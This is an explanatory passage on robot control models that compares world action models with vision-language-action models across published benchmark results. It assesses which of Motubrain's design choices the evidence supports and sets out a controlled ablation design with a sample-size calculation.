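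*OpenWAM* is more critical, concluding that WAMs fit familiar conditions better than VLAs do but generalise less well to unfamiliar ones. Its cleanest comparison is between Fast-WAM and StarVLA, neither of which had robot pretraining. Fast-WAM scored higher on RoboTwin after mixed training, but StarVLA won on LIBERO-Plus by 74.1 to 51.5 per cent.

They suggest that errors accumulate when a model predicts far into the future. This can't explain Fast-WAM's result, because Fast-WAM generates no future video when it controls a robot. Their other explanation fits better, because Fast-WAM's latents preserve the appearance of the pixels and its scores were lowest when the camera moved (16.4 per cent) or the image was noisy (37.7 per cent).

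Large robot datasets are the other main source of strength for VLAs. In a table published by He and colleagues, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which has one of the largest, completed 13.93 per cent of RoboDojo's simulated tasks, compared with 11.92 per cent for OpenWAM's own pretrained model. In Fast-WAM's towel test, the pretrained π0.5 had the highest success rate and the shortest time.

Supporters of WAMs reply that this advantage comes from the data rather than from VLAs themselves. Without its robot pretraining, π0.5 folded towels much worse than every Fast-WAM version that had learned to predict video. Some WAMs trained on large robot datasets also come close to the best VLAs on LIBERO-Plus. In single-arm tests on real robots, OpenWAM's pretrained model succeeded in 99 of 120 attempts, compared with 66 for π0.5. In RoboDojo's real-robot tests, the OpenWAM model completed 24.4 per cent of attempts,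 compared with 12.8 per cent for π0.5.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds that WAMs often disturb unrelated objects less, and that their internal features relate more to the future. It cautions that these associations, found in simulation, don't show that predicting the future causes the better behaviour. OpenWAM's developers conclude that enough varied data can make up for the weaknesses of either approach.

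### Which of Motubrain's choices the studies support

OpenWAM provides good evidence for Motubrain's use of separate video and action streams. In its experiments on RoboTwin, a network with two streams and shared attention succeeded in 92.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 85.5 per cent for a single stream. Adding a vision-language model as a third stream raised this only to 92.6 per cent. Removing the vision-language model that Motus had used therefore probably did little harm to Motubrain's performance on familiar tasks. The loss could be greater with unfamiliar instructions, which this test didn't cover and which Motubrain 2.0 later found difficult.

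Adding human video to the pretraining data also seems to help. In OpenWAM's experiments, 600 hours of mixed human and robot recordings led to better generalisation than 600 hours of robot recordings alone. It made little difference whether the model learned from the two kinds of recording in turn or together.

Motubrain freezes a rough video and then refines only the actions. This fits the finding that models tolerate noise in the predicted future. It fits less well with OpenWAM's test of denoising schedules, in which denoising either video or actions ahead of the other did no better than denoising both at the same pace. To gain speed, Motubrain's developers accepted the risk of a less effective schedule.

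The one-way attention that makes this possible may lower success rates in pretrained models such as Motubrain. In OpenWAM's experiments, letting video tokens also attend to actions consistently improved success rates after robot pretraining, but made almost no difference without it.

The benefit of training on many kinds of prediction together is also doubtful. Tang and colleagues list Motubrain among the models that do this, and in their experiments, training on all four objectives from the start worked slightly worse than training on imitation alone. Motubrain's heavy video noise may reduce the problem, because it leaves little training time for inverse dynamics.

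The largest gap in the evidence concerns unfamiliar conditions. Vidu's encoder compresses several frames together, and Tang and colleagues found that latents of this kind did better in familiar conditions but worse in changed ones. Motubrain's developers add noise to the current image, which might help, but they published no test with a moved camera or a noisy picture.

### Why Motubrain's own results can't settle the question

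The Motubrain Team's ablations vary the image history, the robot pretraining and the H-bridge, but not the video loss. The team's comparisons with VLAs don't isolate the effect of that loss either, because the models differ in many other ways. Motubrain and π0.5, for example, differ in starting weights, robot data, training method and probably size.

Design and tuning alone can have a very large effect. Motus, LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM all have versions that start from Wan 2.2, skip robot pretraining and learn from the same RoboTwin mixture. All three predict video, yet they scored 77.3, 80.6 and 91.8 per cent, according to Yuan and colleagues. That 14.5-point range is larger than the effect of removing Fast-WAM's video loss and almost as large as Motubrain's average lead of 16 points over π0.5.

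A proper test would use one network of fixed size, with the same robot recordings and the same amount of computation for every version. Four versions would separate the three claims:

| Starting weights | Video loss in robot training | Future video at run time | What the step from the row above tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | No | |
| Vidu | No | No | Pretraining on video |
| Vidu | Yes | No | Predicting video during robot training |
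| Vidu | Yes | Yes | Generating video at run time |

A fifth version, with a vision-language model of the same size at the start, would bring in the comparison with VLAs.

Predicting video adds computation to each training step, so the versions without it should get more steps to keep total computation equal. All versions should first learn only from recordings that include actions. A second round could then add video without actions for the versions that can use it, since learning from such video is one of the main advantages claimed for WAMs. The researchers would also have to tune each version equally well, train it several times with different random seeds, and test it in both familiar and changed conditions.

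The number of attempts depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual level of confidence, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

attempts. A difference as large as Fast-WAM's on RoboTwin, 84 against 92 per cent, would take about 255 attempts per version. The smaller gain that Tang and colleagues measured on LIBERO-Plus would take about 2,400. The 5,624 trials from Motubrain 2.0's public training would have been enough for the larger effect, with all five versions and several training runs of each.
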